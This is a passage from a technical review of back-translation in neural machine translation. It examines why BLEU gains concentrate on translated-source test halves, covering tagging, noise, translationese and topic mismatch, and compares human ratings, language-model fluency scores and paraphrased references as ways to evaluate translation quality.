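Burchell, Birch and Heafield (2022), in *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, found the same imbalance in a language pair where bitext really is scarce. They had 202,000 sentence pairs for Turkish and English, and 3.97 million for Icelandic and English, and back-translated between 3 and 9 million sentences with several methods. For every method, the percentage gain in BLEU was larger when the source was a translation. The imbalance was smaller with nucleus sampling, which draws words at random from the likeliest candidates that together make up a set share of the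 probability, here 95%. Nucleus sampling also gave the best overall scores in nearly all cases. Its average gain was 2.88 BLEU points, compared with 2.24 for a smaller set made by beam search.

Between these extremes, results depend on the quality of the back-translations. Bogoychev and Sennrich trained Estonian-to-English systems on 0.9 million sentence pairs and 2.9 million back-translated sentences. Their weaker English-to-Estonian model scored 12 BLEU on development data and their better one scored 18. On the 2018 test set, synthetic data from the weaker model lowered the direct score by 1.5 points and raised the reversed score by 2.2. Data from the better model raised the direct score by 2.1 and the reversed score by 7.4. In French, by contrast, the worse back-translations did less harm to the direct half. Perhaps a model that scores 12 often produces sources that have little to do with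 the target sentence, whereas both French models were good enough to avoid that.

For Finnish, with 3.1 million pairs and 14.5 million back-translated sentences, the direct half lost again. Even with the better of two models, it fell by 1.1 to 2.0 points on the test sets from 2015 to 2017, while the reversed half rose by 5.2 to 7.7. Two languages are too few to place the turning point between 1 and 3 million pairs, and Freitag and colleagues had gains on the direct half with 5 million.

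Back-translation also raises BLEU on tests made up only of natural source text when bitext is scarce. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation*, had 47,500 sentence pairs for Nepali to English and about 18,000 for English to Myanmar (Burmese). Back-translation raised BLEU by 1.9 points in both, from 20.4 to 22.3 and from 28.1 to 30.0. Their systems used tags marking the original language of each training sentence, which may have helped. Repeated forward translation reached 22.1 for Nepali and 31.9 for Myanmar, and the two methods together reached 22.9 and 32.4. The Myanmar comparison favours forward translation, because there were 5 million English sentences to translate forwards and only 100,000 Myanmar sentences to translate back.

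These results agree with a remark in *Translationese as a Language in “Multilingual” NMT*, which left out languages with little bitext because general quality problems would overshadow translationese there.

Developers now also use back-translation to teach existing language models a new language, and here the imbalance may disappear. In *Back-Translation Still Matters*, Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026) trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model with 1,000 sentence pairs, plus 40,000 sentences in English and 40,000 in Odia or Swahili. They tested it partly on Flores-200, a benchmark made by translating English text into about 200 languages. The source text is therefore natural for translation out of English, as in the direct half of a WMT set, and translated for translation into English.

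Bathla and colleagues measured the gains with ChrF++, which resembles BLEU but relies mainly on short sequences of characters. With training sources made by beam search, back-translation added 6.8 points from English into Odia and 5.7 from Odia into English. For Swahili, the gains were 7.8 and 4.6. The larger gains were thus in translation from English, where the source text was natural. But before this training the model was fluent in English and weak in Odia and Swahili, so it had more to gain when translating into those two languages, whichever side of the test was the original.

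## Why do the BLEU gains fall on translated source sentences?

The main reason seems to be that the references on the reversed half are natural text. A system trained on millions of natural German sentences writes German that matches a journalist's wording more often than it matches a translator's. When Edunov and colleagues scored the same outputs against translated references, most or all of the gain disappeared. Researchers have proposed two other explanations. One is that translated test sentences resemble the synthetic sources used in training, which seems to matter when beam search produced those sources. The other is that the reversed half covers the same kind of news as the back-translated data, though the evidence that this matters is weaker.

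### The double-translation experiment

A back-translation system learns from a very large number of machine-translated source sentences. It may therefore handle a translated test sentence better than a natural one. If this explains the gains, changing the test source from natural to translated text should help a back-translation system more than one trained only on bitext.

The two halves of a test set can't settle this, because they contain different sentences. Edunov and colleagues got around the problem by making a translated version of each natural source. For English to German, the experiment had four steps:

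1. Take 500 news sentences first written in English.
2. Have professional translators put them into German. These translations are the references.
3. Have professional translators put the German back into English, which gives a second English version of each sentence.
4. Run both English versions through both systems, and score all the outputs against the same German references.

The other three directions followed the same plan. The table gives BLEU scores.

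| Direction | Bitext only, natural source | Bitext only, translated source | Change | With back-translation, natural source | With back-translation, translated source | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 33.7 | 39.7 | +6.0 | 32.3 | 39.2 | +6.9 |
| German to English | 40.3 | 46.9 | +6.6 | 38.6 | 45.6 | +7.0 |
| English to Russian | 31.3 | 42.8 | +11.5 | 31.9 | 44.0 | +12.1 |
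| Russian to English | 43.8 | 49.9 | +6.1 | 41.2 | 47.6 | +6.4 |

Both systems scored much higher on the translated sources. In every direction the back-translation system gained more than the other, but only by 0.3 to 0.9 points. On the real test halves, the effect of back-translation is 7.4 to 11.1 points larger on reversed sentences than on direct ones, so a translated source alone accounts for very little of that difference.

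The general rise in scores may occur because translated English is simpler, or just because it is closer to the reference, which the translators in step 3 worked from. If the first translator dropped a detail, the second English version lacks it too. Simplicity probably plays some part, because human raters who judged the outputs against the source also gave both systems higher scores on translated sources in all four directions.

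The design leaves several possibilities open. People translated the test sentences, but a machine produced the training sources by drawing words at random, so the two may not be much alike. The test sentences were also still English news after two translations, while the back-translated data was German news. Most importantly, the references were all translations. If a translated source led the back-translation system to write more natural German, its BLEU score would not rise here, although it would on the reversed half.

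### Tags on synthetic sources

Marie and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that back-translation makes a system overfit to the features of machine-translated text, so that it handles human translations well and natural text badly. Their evidence comes from a technique that *Tagged Back-Translation* (Caswell, Chelba and Grangier, 2019) introduced. Developers put a reserved token, or tag, at the start of every synthetic source sentence and leave the bitext untagged. Test sentences normally have no tag, so the system treats them like bitext.

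Without tags, back-translation lowered BLEU on natural text in all 32 of Marie and colleagues' comparisons. With tags, the change ranged from −1.0 to +1.5. For English to French in 2014, untagged back-translation lowered BLEU by 12.1 points, while tagged back-translation raised it by 1.5. Both systems trained on the same sentences, so tagging the synthetic data to distinguish it from the bitext was enough to avoid the loss.

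Marie and colleagues then added the tag to test sentences, which marks them as back-translated. The table shows the change in BLEU relative to the same sentences without the tag.

| Direction | Test set | Tag on natural sources | Tag on translated sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 2017 | −2.0 | +1.6 |
| German to English | 2018 | −2.6 | +3.4 |
| English to German | 2017 | −5.9 | +0.8 |
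| English to German | 2018 | −9.6 | +1.6 |
| French to English | 2012 | −7.5 | −3.1 |
| French to English | 2015 | −4.9 | +1.4 |
| English to French | 2012 | −10.1 | −0.3 |
| English to French | 2015 | −11.1 | +3.6 |

The tag lowered every score on natural text and raised six of the eight scores on translated text. For German to English, it brought the scores on translated sentences to 42.8 and 53.8, the same as those of the system trained without tags. The tagged system had evidently learned two ways of translating, and the tag switched between them.

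Both exceptions come from the 2012 French–English set. Marie and colleagues suggest that the translated text in that set differs in character from the back-translations. Another explanation is that most of the set's translated sentences came from a third language, so their references are translations too. The tag helped on all six sets with natural references, which would make sense if the tag changes how the system generates output as well as how it processes the source.

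A tag can't separate the competing explanations, because a tagged training pair differs from most bitext in three ways: its source is machine-translated, its target is natural text, and its subject comes from the target language's press. The system could be responding to any of these.

Tags made much less difference when bitext was scarce. With 200,000 sentence pairs, they changed the scores on natural text by −1.2 to +2.8 points compared with untagged back-translation. Marie and colleagues assume that back-translations of such low quality have little in common with human translations, so the system is less likely to confuse the two.

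### Noise as a marker

Developers had already found that noise improves back-translation. The usual method deletes a tenth of the words in each synthetic source, replaces another tenth with a filler token, and shuffles the rest so that no word moves more than three places. "Raise the child, love the child." might become "Raise child love child, the." *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* had attributed the benefit to more varied sources. Caswell and colleagues argue that the noise helps mainly by marking the sentence as synthetic, and that a tag can mark it without damaging the text.

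They trained English-to-German systems on 5 million sentence pairs and 24 million back-translated sentences. The averages cover the test sets from 2013 to 2018.

| Synthetic data added to the bitext | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| Back-translations as generated | 33.1 |
| With deletions, blanks and shuffling | 34.7 |
| With shuffling only | 34.6 |
| With a tag | 34.8 |
| With a tag and all the noise | 34.5 |

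Noise and tags gave almost the same benefit, and combining them added nothing. This fits the idea that they do the same thing, but it doesn't rule out a coincidence. In the first of two more persuasive experiments, Caswell and colleagues trained a pair of systems on back-translations alone, so there was no bitext to distinguish them from. Noise lowered the average BLEU score from 31.2 to 30.3. If noise worked by making the sources more varied, it should still have helped.

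When noise was added to the bitext as well as the back-translations, it could no longer distinguish the two, and the average BLEU score was 32.1. Tagging the back-translations then raised the average to 33.5. This gain of about 1.5 points is nearly the same as the 1.6 points that noise had contributed when it was added only to the back-translations.

Noise seems to work as a marker without doing much harm because it destroys little information. A system trained entirely on scrambled English sources, with no synthetic data, still scored 25.6 BLEU on well-formed English from the 2017 test set, compared with 28.1 for normal training.

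Caswell and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each source token influences the output. In the tagged system, the tag received more than five times the average weight. The system trained on plain back-translations had unusually concentrated attention, which they interpret as a sign of word-by-word translation. Adding either noise or a tag to the back-translations prevented this.

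Adding the tag to test sentences lowered BLEU by 2.9 points on average and led the system to copy more words straight from the source. The overlap between source and output rose from 8.9% of words to 10.7%, close to the 11.4% in the back-translated data and well above the 5.9% in the bitext. So with the tag, the system reproduced some of the flaws of the machine translations it had learned from.

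Noise is less dependable than a tag. For English to Romanian, with only 0.6 million sentence pairs, plain back-translation scored 32.6 BLEU, noise reduced that to 32.0, and a tag raised it to 33.0. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a later study on a larger scale, also supports tagging. Its multilingual system used separate tags for automatically mined sentence pairs, back-translations from a neural model and back-translations from an older statistical model, and this worked better than a single tag for all the additional data.

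### Beam search and random draws

Caswell and colleagues' finding may reconcile the two conflicting papers. Edunov and colleagues generated their back-translations by random sampling, while Marie and colleagues used beam search. Perhaps the errors from random sampling mark the synthetic sources much as deliberate noise does. Edunov and colleagues' system could then distinguish a careful human translation from its synthetic training data, while Marie and colleagues' could not. Neither paper tested this inference, and the controls in *Tagged Back-Translation* used deliberate noise rather than random sampling.

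*Text Style Transfer Back-Translation* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides a partial test because it compares all the methods on the same data. Its English-to-German systems used 5.2 million sentence pairs and 226.2 million German sentences. The paper reports average BLEU and COMET scores over the 2014 to 2018 test sets. COMET is a neural metric trained to predict human ratings from the source, the output and the reference.

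| Synthetic sources | BLEU, direct half | BLEU, reversed half | COMET, direct half | COMET, reversed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bitext only) | 35.2 | 28.9 | 50.1 | 59.7 |
| Beam search | 28.5 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 65.4 |
| Random draws | 32.7 | 40.2 | 54.5 | 69.5 |
| Beam search with noise | 36.2 | 36.4 | 53.4 | 66.9 |
| Beam search with a tag | 36.6 | 36.7 | 56.0 | 67.6 |

The COMET scores support the reconciliation. Training on back-translations produced by plain beam search badly damaged translation of natural text, while using random sampling improved it about as much as adding noise or a tag did.

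The BLEU scores show that random draws do not work exactly like a tag. With random draws, the change in BLEU was 13.8 points higher on the reversed half than on the direct half, almost the same as the 14.2 points with beam search. Noise and tags cut that difference to about 6.5 points. Random draws may prevent the damage to natural text but leave the system writing natural-sounding German for every input, which lowers BLEU wherever the reference is a translation. With a tag, the system can keep that style for tagged input and translate untagged test sentences in the style of the bitext.

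Wei and colleagues also changed the source style directly. They translated natural English into German and back, and trained a model to recover the original English from the result. They then applied this model to the synthetic sources and left the German targets unchanged. If it matters how closely test sources resemble training sources, making the training sources more natural should improve translation of natural input.

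With beam search, restyling the sources raised BLEU on the direct half from 28.5 to 33.0 and COMET from 28.0 to 51.6. This did not make the sources more accurate. Three professionals compared 300 sentences before and after restyling, and each judged more of them worse (53 to 65) than better (23 to 27). With random draws, restyling barely changed the scores on the direct half; BLEU went from 32.7 to 32.6 and COMET from 54.5 to 55.9.

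These results are fairly good evidence that resemblance between sources explains the losses on natural text with beam search. It explains little with random draws, which is what Edunov and colleagues found. However, a classifier judged only about 20% of the restyled English to be natural, compared with 86% of real English, so the restyled sources may still have had a recognisable character that worked like a tag.

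### Natural targets and natural references

Back-translation should also move a system's output closer to references that journalists wrote, because the target side of every back-translated pair was originally written in the target language, whereas some bitext targets are translations.

Edunov and colleagues' extra translations make it possible to test this. For the reversed half, translators put the English source back into German, so the researchers could score the same outputs against both a translated reference and the original one. The table shows the BLEU difference between the back-translation system and the bitext-only system for every combination the researchers measured.

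| News first written in | Source | Reference | English to German | German to English | English to Russian | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source language | Natural | Translated | −1.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 | −2.6 |
| Source language | Translated | Translated | −0.5 | −1.3 | +1.2 | −2.3 |
| Target language | Translated | Natural | +7.6 | +5.7 | +10.1 | +8.5 |
| Target language | Translated | Translated | +2.3 | −2.4 | +0.9 | −5.7 |

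Large gains appear only with a natural reference. The last two rows have the same systems, sources and outputs, but replacing the natural reference removes between 5.3 and 14.2 points of the advantage. In the first two rows, changing the source from natural to translated adds less than 1 point.

The translated references may exaggerate the effect. Translators who work sentence by sentence can produce wording close to a machine's. For German to English, the bitext-only system scored 43.0 against the original English and 63.6 against the translated version. The second score is so high that it suggests a very literal translation. A less literal system would lose points against such a reference even if its output was just as good. But references on the direct half are also translations of the source, so the same penalty probably applies there.

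### Translationese as an output language

Systems can learn to produce natural or translated-sounding text on demand, and the choice changes BLEU in opposite directions on the two halves of the test set. *Translationese as a Language in “Multilingual” NMT* borrows a method from multilingual translation, in which one network handles several languages and a token at the start of the input selects the output language. The paper treats natural French and translated French as two such languages.

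Researchers tagged the training pairs whose French a classifier judged to be natural. At test time, they could add the tag to natural English to request natural French, a combination that appeared in no training pair.

The table gives average BLEU for English to French on the 2014 and 2015 test sets. These systems used 41 million sentence pairs and no back-translation.

| System and requested output | Direct half | Reversed half |
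|---|---|---|
| Trained without tags | 39.5 | 44.5 |
| Trained with tags, translated style | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| Trained with tags, natural style | 37.7 | 45.0 |

Asking the same system for natural French lowered the direct score by 2.3 points and raised the reversed score by 2.5. This is a smaller version of the pattern that back-translation produces, though the training data contained no synthetic source sentences.

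On the direct half of the 2014 set, people preferred the output with the lower BLEU score. The natural style scored 41.5 and the untagged system 43.9, but raters preferred the natural style for fluency in 31.9% of comparisons and the untagged system in 26.6%. They also rated the natural style as more accurate, at 4.72 versus 4.51 on a six-point scale. In one example, the untagged system translated "tax free" literally as *libre d'impôt*, which French documents rarely use, while the natural style produced *pas imposable*, "not taxable".

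The method did not carry over to German. With the same kind of classifier, requesting natural German lowered the direct score from 36.0 to 28.3. The reversed score rose only from 29.4 to 29.8, still below the 30.0 of a system without tags. The researchers suggest that 5 million sentence pairs were too few to split between two styles.

They also interpret tagged back-translation differently, as a rough way of labelling pairs whose target is natural. In an English-to-French system with 39 million back-translated sentences, adding the tag to test sentences lowered the direct score from 40.8 to 38.4 and raised the reversed score from 47.5 to 49.8. They then put the same tag on bitext pairs with apparently natural French. When each half of the test set used the setting that suited it better, the overall score rose slightly, from 45.5 to 45.7. If the tag worked only by signalling machine errors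 in the source, using it on human translations should have done some harm. But those pairs still have translated sources, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of source style.

Wei and colleagues found signs that source style and output style are linked even in ordinary systems. Their classifier judged only 5.5% of English sentences natural when a machine had translated them from natural German, but 51.9% when a machine had translated natural English into German and back. They explain that bitext pairs natural text with translated text in both directions, so a system learns to turn each into the other. The subject matter could also have influenced the classifier, since the sentences translated into German and back began as English news.

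### Differences in news topics

Shared subject matter could also explain some of the gain, because the reversed half of the test set and the back-translated data both come from target-language news. Bogoychev and Sennrich point out that French news covers topics like local elections in Quebec, while the English news in WMT test sets is mostly about American or international affairs.

To separate subject from style, they trained two English language models, one on natural English news and one on French news that a machine had translated into English. They then measured each model's perplexity on test texts, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. The most informative test text was English news that people had translated into French and a machine had translated back into English, because it has the subjects of English news and the style of a translation.

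| English text | Model trained on natural English news | Model trained on translated French news |
|---|---|---|
| English news as written | 101.9 | 118.7 |
| English news translated into French and back | 98.0 | 99.7 |
| French news translated by machine | 102.3 | 94.4 |
| French news translated by people | 114.0 | 111.9 |

On the round-trip text the two models were nearly tied. Bogoychev and Sennrich conclude that subject and style both matter and roughly cancel out, but their French models cast doubt on this balance. For French that people had translated from English, the model trained on machine-translated English news did worse than the one trained on natural French, 118.0 to 114.0, even though it matched the text in both subject and style. Its training text came from random draws and contained errors, which may have made it a poorer model overall. If the same problem affected the English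 model, the tie would understate the effect of style.

In a second experiment, they trained a French-to-English system only on synthetic data, half made from French news and half from English news. Each target began with a tag for the original language, so the system had to predict the origin from the French source. It labelled 89.4% of natural French test sentences as French in origin, but only 51% of sentences that people had translated from English. Its accuracy on the two groups (89.4% and 49%) averages about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

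People had translated the test sentences, so the system can't have relied only on machine errors. It must have used the subject matter or features that human and machine translations share, but the experiment doesn't show which. The recognition was also imperfect, since the system treated half of the human translations as natural French. Its training sources came from random sampling, so this imperfect recognition fits the small effect of translated sources in the double-translation experiment.

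Wang and colleagues argue more strongly for the role of subject matter, calling its effect language coverage bias. They sorted bitext by its probable original language and trained Chinese-to-English systems on each half. The system trained on the half first written in Chinese scored 27.8 BLEU on development data, compared with 20.6 for the half first written in English and 27.5 for all the bitext. The system trained on English-origin pairs tended to leave out specifics. For example, its translation of a sentence about the hairy crabs of Bacheng mentioned neither the crabs nor the town.

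The vocabulary of the two halves differed mostly in nouns, verbs and adjectives, and much less in function words, which suggests they differ more in subject than in style. The sorting method may have caused part of this difference. Wang and colleagues assigned each pair according to whether its source side was more typical of source-language news than its target side was of target-language news, so pairs on different subjects would tend to end up in different halves. However, the method identified the original language well on test sets where it was known, scoring 84 to 92 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

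They also think subject matter explains why tags help back-translation but not forward translation. For German to English, tagging the back-translated data brought the score back up from 38.1 to 41.5, just above the bitext-only system's 41.4. For forward translation out of English, tags lowered all three scores by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Forward-translated data starts from source-language news, so it covers the same subjects as a natural test set and there is no reason to separate it with a tag. But it also matches that test set in having natural sources and translated targets, so the other explanations predict the same result.

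Shen and colleagues devised a score for the difference in topics. They take text first written in the target language and human translations of text first written in the source language, so that both collections are in one language, and measure how similar the documents are in topic:

score = (s_ST + s_TS) / (s_SS + s_TT)

Here s_ST and s_TS are the average similarity between a document of source-language origin and one of target-language origin, and s_SS and s_TT are the average similarities within each collection. A score of 1 means that the topics match, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. WMT data scored 0.79 for German and English and 0.65 for Chinese and English. In experiments where Shen and colleagues controlled the mismatch, back-translation became less effective as the topics diverged, so a large enough mismatch does reduce its benefit.

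The effect of topic differences is harder to see in the WMT results. Chinese and English news differ more in topic than German and English news, yet in Wang and colleagues' experiments untagged back-translation lowered the score on natural text for German but not for Chinese. The amounts of bitext also differed, so this is only weak evidence.

The reference experiment by Edunov and colleagues allows a closer comparison because two of its conditions differ mainly in whether the news was first written in the source or the target language. In both, the source and the reference are translations. If familiar topics produced the gains, back-translation should do better on target-language news. It did so only for English to German, where it scored 2.3 points above the bitext-only system on target-language news and 0.5 points below it on source-language news. In the other three directions, it did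 slightly or clearly worse on target-language news.

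## Does back-translation improve the translation of natural text, and can BLEU show it?

Back-translation improves the translation of natural text, according to people who have rated the results. The improvement is clearest in fluency, meaning how grammatical and natural the output is, and BLEU mostly fails to reflect it. The score for a whole test set overstates the BLEU gain on natural text, because most of the overall gain comes from the reversed half. The score for the direct half avoids this problem but can hide a real improvement, because its references are translations. Dropping the reversed sentences, as WMT did in 2019, removed the overstatement, but BLEU could still fail to show an improvement.

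### Human ratings

Edunov and colleagues had certified professional translators rate the output of the systems in their double-translation experiment. The raters saw the source sentence and one translation, without the reference, and scored the translation's correctness and completeness from 1 to 100. They did not know which system had produced it. Three people rated each translation, and the researchers repeated the ratings where the three disagreed by more than 30 points. The table gives standardised scores.

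| Direction | Direct half, bitext only | Direct half, with back-translation | Change | Reversed half, bitext only | Reversed half, with back-translation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −0.18 | −0.05 | +0.13 | −0.01 | 0.10 | +0.11 |
| German to English | −0.07 | 0.03 | +0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | +0.07 |
| English to Russian | −0.66 | −0.35 | +0.31 | 0.06 | 0.16 | +0.10 |
| Russian to English | −0.37 | −0.12 | +0.25 | −0.02 | 0.07 | +0.09 |

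All eight gains in human evaluation are statistically significant, and in every direction the gain is larger on the direct half, where the source is natural text. The same systems had large BLEU gains only on the reversed half. The human gains on the two halves are almost equal for German, but for Russian the gain is about three times as large on natural text. Part of the reason may be that the Russian systems trained on bitext alone did badly on natural text, which left more room to improve.

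Bogoychev and Sennrich had four native English speakers rate French-to-English output. The raters scored fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning the translation preserves), each on a scale from 1 to 5. The sample had 504 sentences from each half of the test sets. The systems' synthetic data came from the older of the two kinds of network that the researchers tried.

| | Fluency, direct half | Fluency, reversed half | Adequacy, direct half | Adequacy, reversed half |
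|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitext only | 3.87 | 3.96 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| With back-translation | 4.05 | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.14 |
| With forward translation | 3.60 | 3.70 | 4.10 | 3.98 |

Back-translation raised fluency on both halves, and slightly more on the direct half. Forward translation had the best BLEU scores on the direct half in most years, but raters scored it lowest in all four columns. The adequacy scores on the direct half did not differ significantly. Individual fluency ratings were unreliable, with an average kappa of 0.16 between raters, but the fluency differences between the three systems were far too large to be due to chance.

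In both studies, people preferred the back-translation system's output on natural text, but the results differ on whether it was also more accurate. Edunov and colleagues' raters scored correctness and completeness and saw an improvement. Bogoychev and Sennrich's raters saw no improvement in adequacy on the direct half.

The rating methods may explain the difference. Bogoychev and Sennrich's raters judged adequacy against the reference, which is itself a translation in the direct half, so an accurate but freer translation could lose points. In the other study, each translation received a single score, and a rater who liked how a sentence read may have been more lenient about its accuracy. To check whether the standard of comparison mattered, Edunov and colleagues had English–German translations rated against the reference as well as against the source. The two sets of scores had a correlation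 of 0.90, which is evidence against a large effect, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.98.

Freitag and colleagues provide a third set of ratings, for the English-to-German system they trained with noisy back-translations. Crowd workers scored fluency from 1 to 5 and, when shown the source sentence, judged whether the translation contradicted it.

| Test set | Fluency, bitext only | Fluency, with back-translation | Accurate, bitext only | Accurate, with back-translation |
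|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, direct half | 4.49 | 4.64 | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| 2016, reversed half | 4.65 | 4.79 | 95.6% | 98.2% |
| 2017, direct half | 4.52 | 4.65 | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| 2017, reversed half | 4.74 | 4.79 | 97.2% | 98.2% |

Fluency again rose at least as much on natural text as on translated text. Accuracy rose on both halves, but by only about one percentage point on the direct half. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020), a later paper by some of the same researchers, also found an accuracy gain. Raters scored how adequately English-to-German systems conveyed the source sentences of the 2019 test set, which were all natural English. The average rose from 84.5 out of 100 with bitext alone to 87.8 with back-translation.

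All three studies found that people rate the back-translation system's output higher on natural text, and the two that scored fluency separately for each half found that fluency improved there. The evidence for better accuracy is weaker, since one study found no change and another only a small one, but on balance it suggests some improvement.

### Why BLEU misses the improvement

Edunov and colleagues tested how closely each system's output resembles translated and natural German. They used their two English-to-German systems to translate 76 million English news sentences, and trained one language model on each set of outputs. They then measured each model's perplexity on German text written by people. Perplexity is lower when the text is more similar to the output the model was trained on.

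| German test text | Model trained on output of bitext-only system | Model trained on output of back-translation system |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| First written in German | 82.2 | 57.4 |

The two systems' outputs are about equally close to human translations, but the back-translation system's output is much closer to natural German. This fits the BLEU results, where back-translation raises the score substantially only against natural references.

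Both language models learned from translations of the same English sentences, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the gap between 82.2 and 57.4. Subject matter could explain some of the gap between the rows, because the translated German comes from English news, like the training text, whereas the natural German covers German news. The table is therefore better evidence of how the two systems differ than of how far either is from natural German.

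Native speakers also found the back-translation system more fluent more often than the bitext-only system. They compared 100 pairs of outputs in each of three directions without seeing the source. For English to German, they found the back-translation system more fluent in 50 pairs and the bitext-only system more fluent in 33. The counts were 37 and 21 for English to Russian, and 28 and 16 for German to English. Most of the other pairs were draws.

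Metrics that allow more variation in wording did no better than BLEU. Edunov and colleagues scored the English-to-German outputs with four other metrics. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, METEOR accepts synonyms, BEER also compares the output with the reference, and BERTScore compares a neural network's numerical representations of the words. On the direct half, all four gave slightly higher scores to the bitext-only system, which the raters had judged worse. On the reversed half, all four gave clearly higher scores to the system trained with back-translation.

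### Automatic post-editing

BLEU can even fall sharply when people see an improvement. Freitag and colleagues showed this with automatic post-editing, in which a second model corrects the output of a translation system. They built a German post-editor in two steps:

1. Translate 216.5 million German news sentences into English and back into German.
2. Train a model to recover the original German from the round-trip version.

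At test time, the post-editor rewrites a translation system's German output without access to the English source, so it can correct a mistranslation only when the German context reveals the error. In one sentence about a beating, a system had translated "club" as *Club*, which in German means an association. The post-editor changed it to *Schlagstock*, a baton.

The table shows its effect on the output of the bitext-only system for the 2016 test set.

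| | BLEU | Fluency | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct half, before editing | 38.2 | 4.49 | 94.4% |
| Direct half, after editing | 32.2 | 4.59 | 95.0% |
| Reversed half, before editing | 29.9 | 4.65 | 95.6% |
| Reversed half, after editing | 35.7 | 4.77 | 98.4% |

BLEU fell by 6 points on the direct half and rose by nearly 6 on the other, although raters preferred the edited text on both. The gains in human ratings on the direct half are small, so it's safer to conclude that editing didn't make those translations worse than to claim it clearly improved them. Even so, researchers would normally read a 6-point drop in BLEU as a serious decline in quality.

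The same post-editor barely changed the quality of the back-translation system's output. On the direct half, fluency went from 4.64 to 4.63 and accuracy from 95.8% to 96.2%, but BLEU still fell from 38.7 to 32.9 because the wording had moved away from the reference.

Developers can also raise BLEU by making the output sound more like a translation. The tagged English-to-French system in *Translationese as a Language in “Multilingual” NMT* scored 44.6 on the direct half of the 2014 test set when the researchers asked for translated-sounding French, and 41.5 when they asked for natural French. Yet raters found the natural version more fluent in 30.7% of comparisons and the translated-sounding version more fluent in 24.2%.

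### Losses that nobody has checked with human raters

The largest reported losses on natural text come from Marie and colleagues, who evaluated their systems only with BLEU. From English to French, the loss on the 2014 test set grew from 12.1 to 17.6 BLEU points when they back-translated 76.6 million sentences instead of 25 million. Without human ratings, we don't know how much of these losses reflects worse translations.

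The smaller BLEU losses are weak evidence of lower quality. Adding 25 million untagged back-translations lowered German-to-English scores on natural text by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Edunov and colleagues' Russian-to-English system lost 2.6 points on the direct half, but professional translators rated it clearly better than the system without back-translation.

Losses of 12 BLEU points or more are harder to dismiss, since they are at least twice as large as the loss from post-editing. The neural metric COMET also fell steeply on natural text when Wei and colleagues trained a system on plain beam-search output. Part of the larger losses that Marie and colleagues reported therefore probably reflects worse translation, but BLEU alone cannot show how much.

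### Scoring fluency with a language model

Edunov and colleagues recommend human evaluation where possible. Where it isn't, they propose reporting a separate fluency score alongside BLEU. This score is the perplexity of each system's output on the direct half, measured with the same target-language model trained on ordinary web text. The training text must not include the sentences used for back-translation, because the back-translation system would then score better for repeating phrases from that text. Edunov and colleagues trained their language models on 315 million English, 284 million German and 120 million Russian sentences.

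| Direction | Perplexity, bitext only | Perplexity, with back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 78.7 | 74.8 |
| English to German | 52.6 | 48.6 |
| Russian to English | 68.6 | 57.6 |
| English to Russian | 72.4 | 61.7 |

Back-translation lowered perplexity in all four directions, by about 15% for Russian and 5 to 8% for German. Human ratings on the direct half also rose more for Russian than for German.

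The language model scores a translation without the source, so a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning can score well. For this reason, Edunov and colleagues suggest using the score mainly to break ties between systems with similar BLEU. They leave open how to combine the two measures when they conflict, as in Russian to English, where back-translation lowered BLEU by 2.6 points but also lowered perplexity by 11. Predictable wording also lowers perplexity. Translators tend to simplify, so a language model could favour one of the traits of translationese that it was supposed to counteract.

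### Paraphrased references

Another approach is to change the references. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell tried to make translated references less like translations by having linguists rewrite them.

In a trial with 100 sentences, the linguists changed too little to affect the scores. The researchers then told them to paraphrase each sentence as much as possible, using synonyms and a different structure, and to write their version without looking at the original. The usual German translation of the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" keeps the English order. One paraphrase begins with the problems of Harlem's churches, which silence the bells.

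The researchers collected a second set of professional translations and had linguists paraphrase those too. They then compared three English-to-German systems on the 2019 test set.

| | Bitext only | With post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adequacy rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, WMT reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, better-rated of two translations | 35.0 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
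| BLEU, paraphrased WMT reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| BLEU, better-rated of two paraphrases | 12.4 | 12.8 | 13.0 |

With translated references, BLEU ranked the bitext-only system first, although people rated it lowest. Using the better of two reference translations for each sentence did not correct the ranking. With paraphrased references, BLEU ranked the three systems in the same order as people did.

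Paraphrased references also made BLEU agree better with human rankings of the systems entered at WMT. Kendall's τ between the two rose from 0.72 to 0.79 for the 22 entries in 2019, and from 0.75 to 0.91 for the direct half of the 2018 set. Human raters put Facebook's 2019 entry, which relied heavily on back-translation, in first place. It scored 43.6 BLEU against the standard reference, while a Microsoft entry that raters ranked lower scored 46.0. Against the paraphrased reference, Facebook's entry scored 15.1 and Microsoft's scored 14.2.

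The matching phrases suggest why. When Freitag, Grangier and Caswell compared Facebook's output with the standard reference, the most frequent four-token match, occurring 28 times, was the German for "he said" with its punctuation. Such matches depend on keeping the source's sentence structure. With the paraphrased reference, the most frequent matches were specific content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" or the magnitude of an earthquake.

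Raters gave the paraphrased references lower adequacy scores than the translations they were based on, at 81.8 compared with 85.3 for the WMT reference. The rewriting may have lost some meaning. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell suspect that raters also find it easier to approve a translation that follows the structure of the source. If so, the human ratings of back-translation may also be too low.

The BLEU scores are also very low, and only 0.4 points separate the three systems on the paraphrased WMT reference, so a little random variation could change their order. All the tests were from English into German. Extending the method to a new test set means paying linguists to rewrite it.

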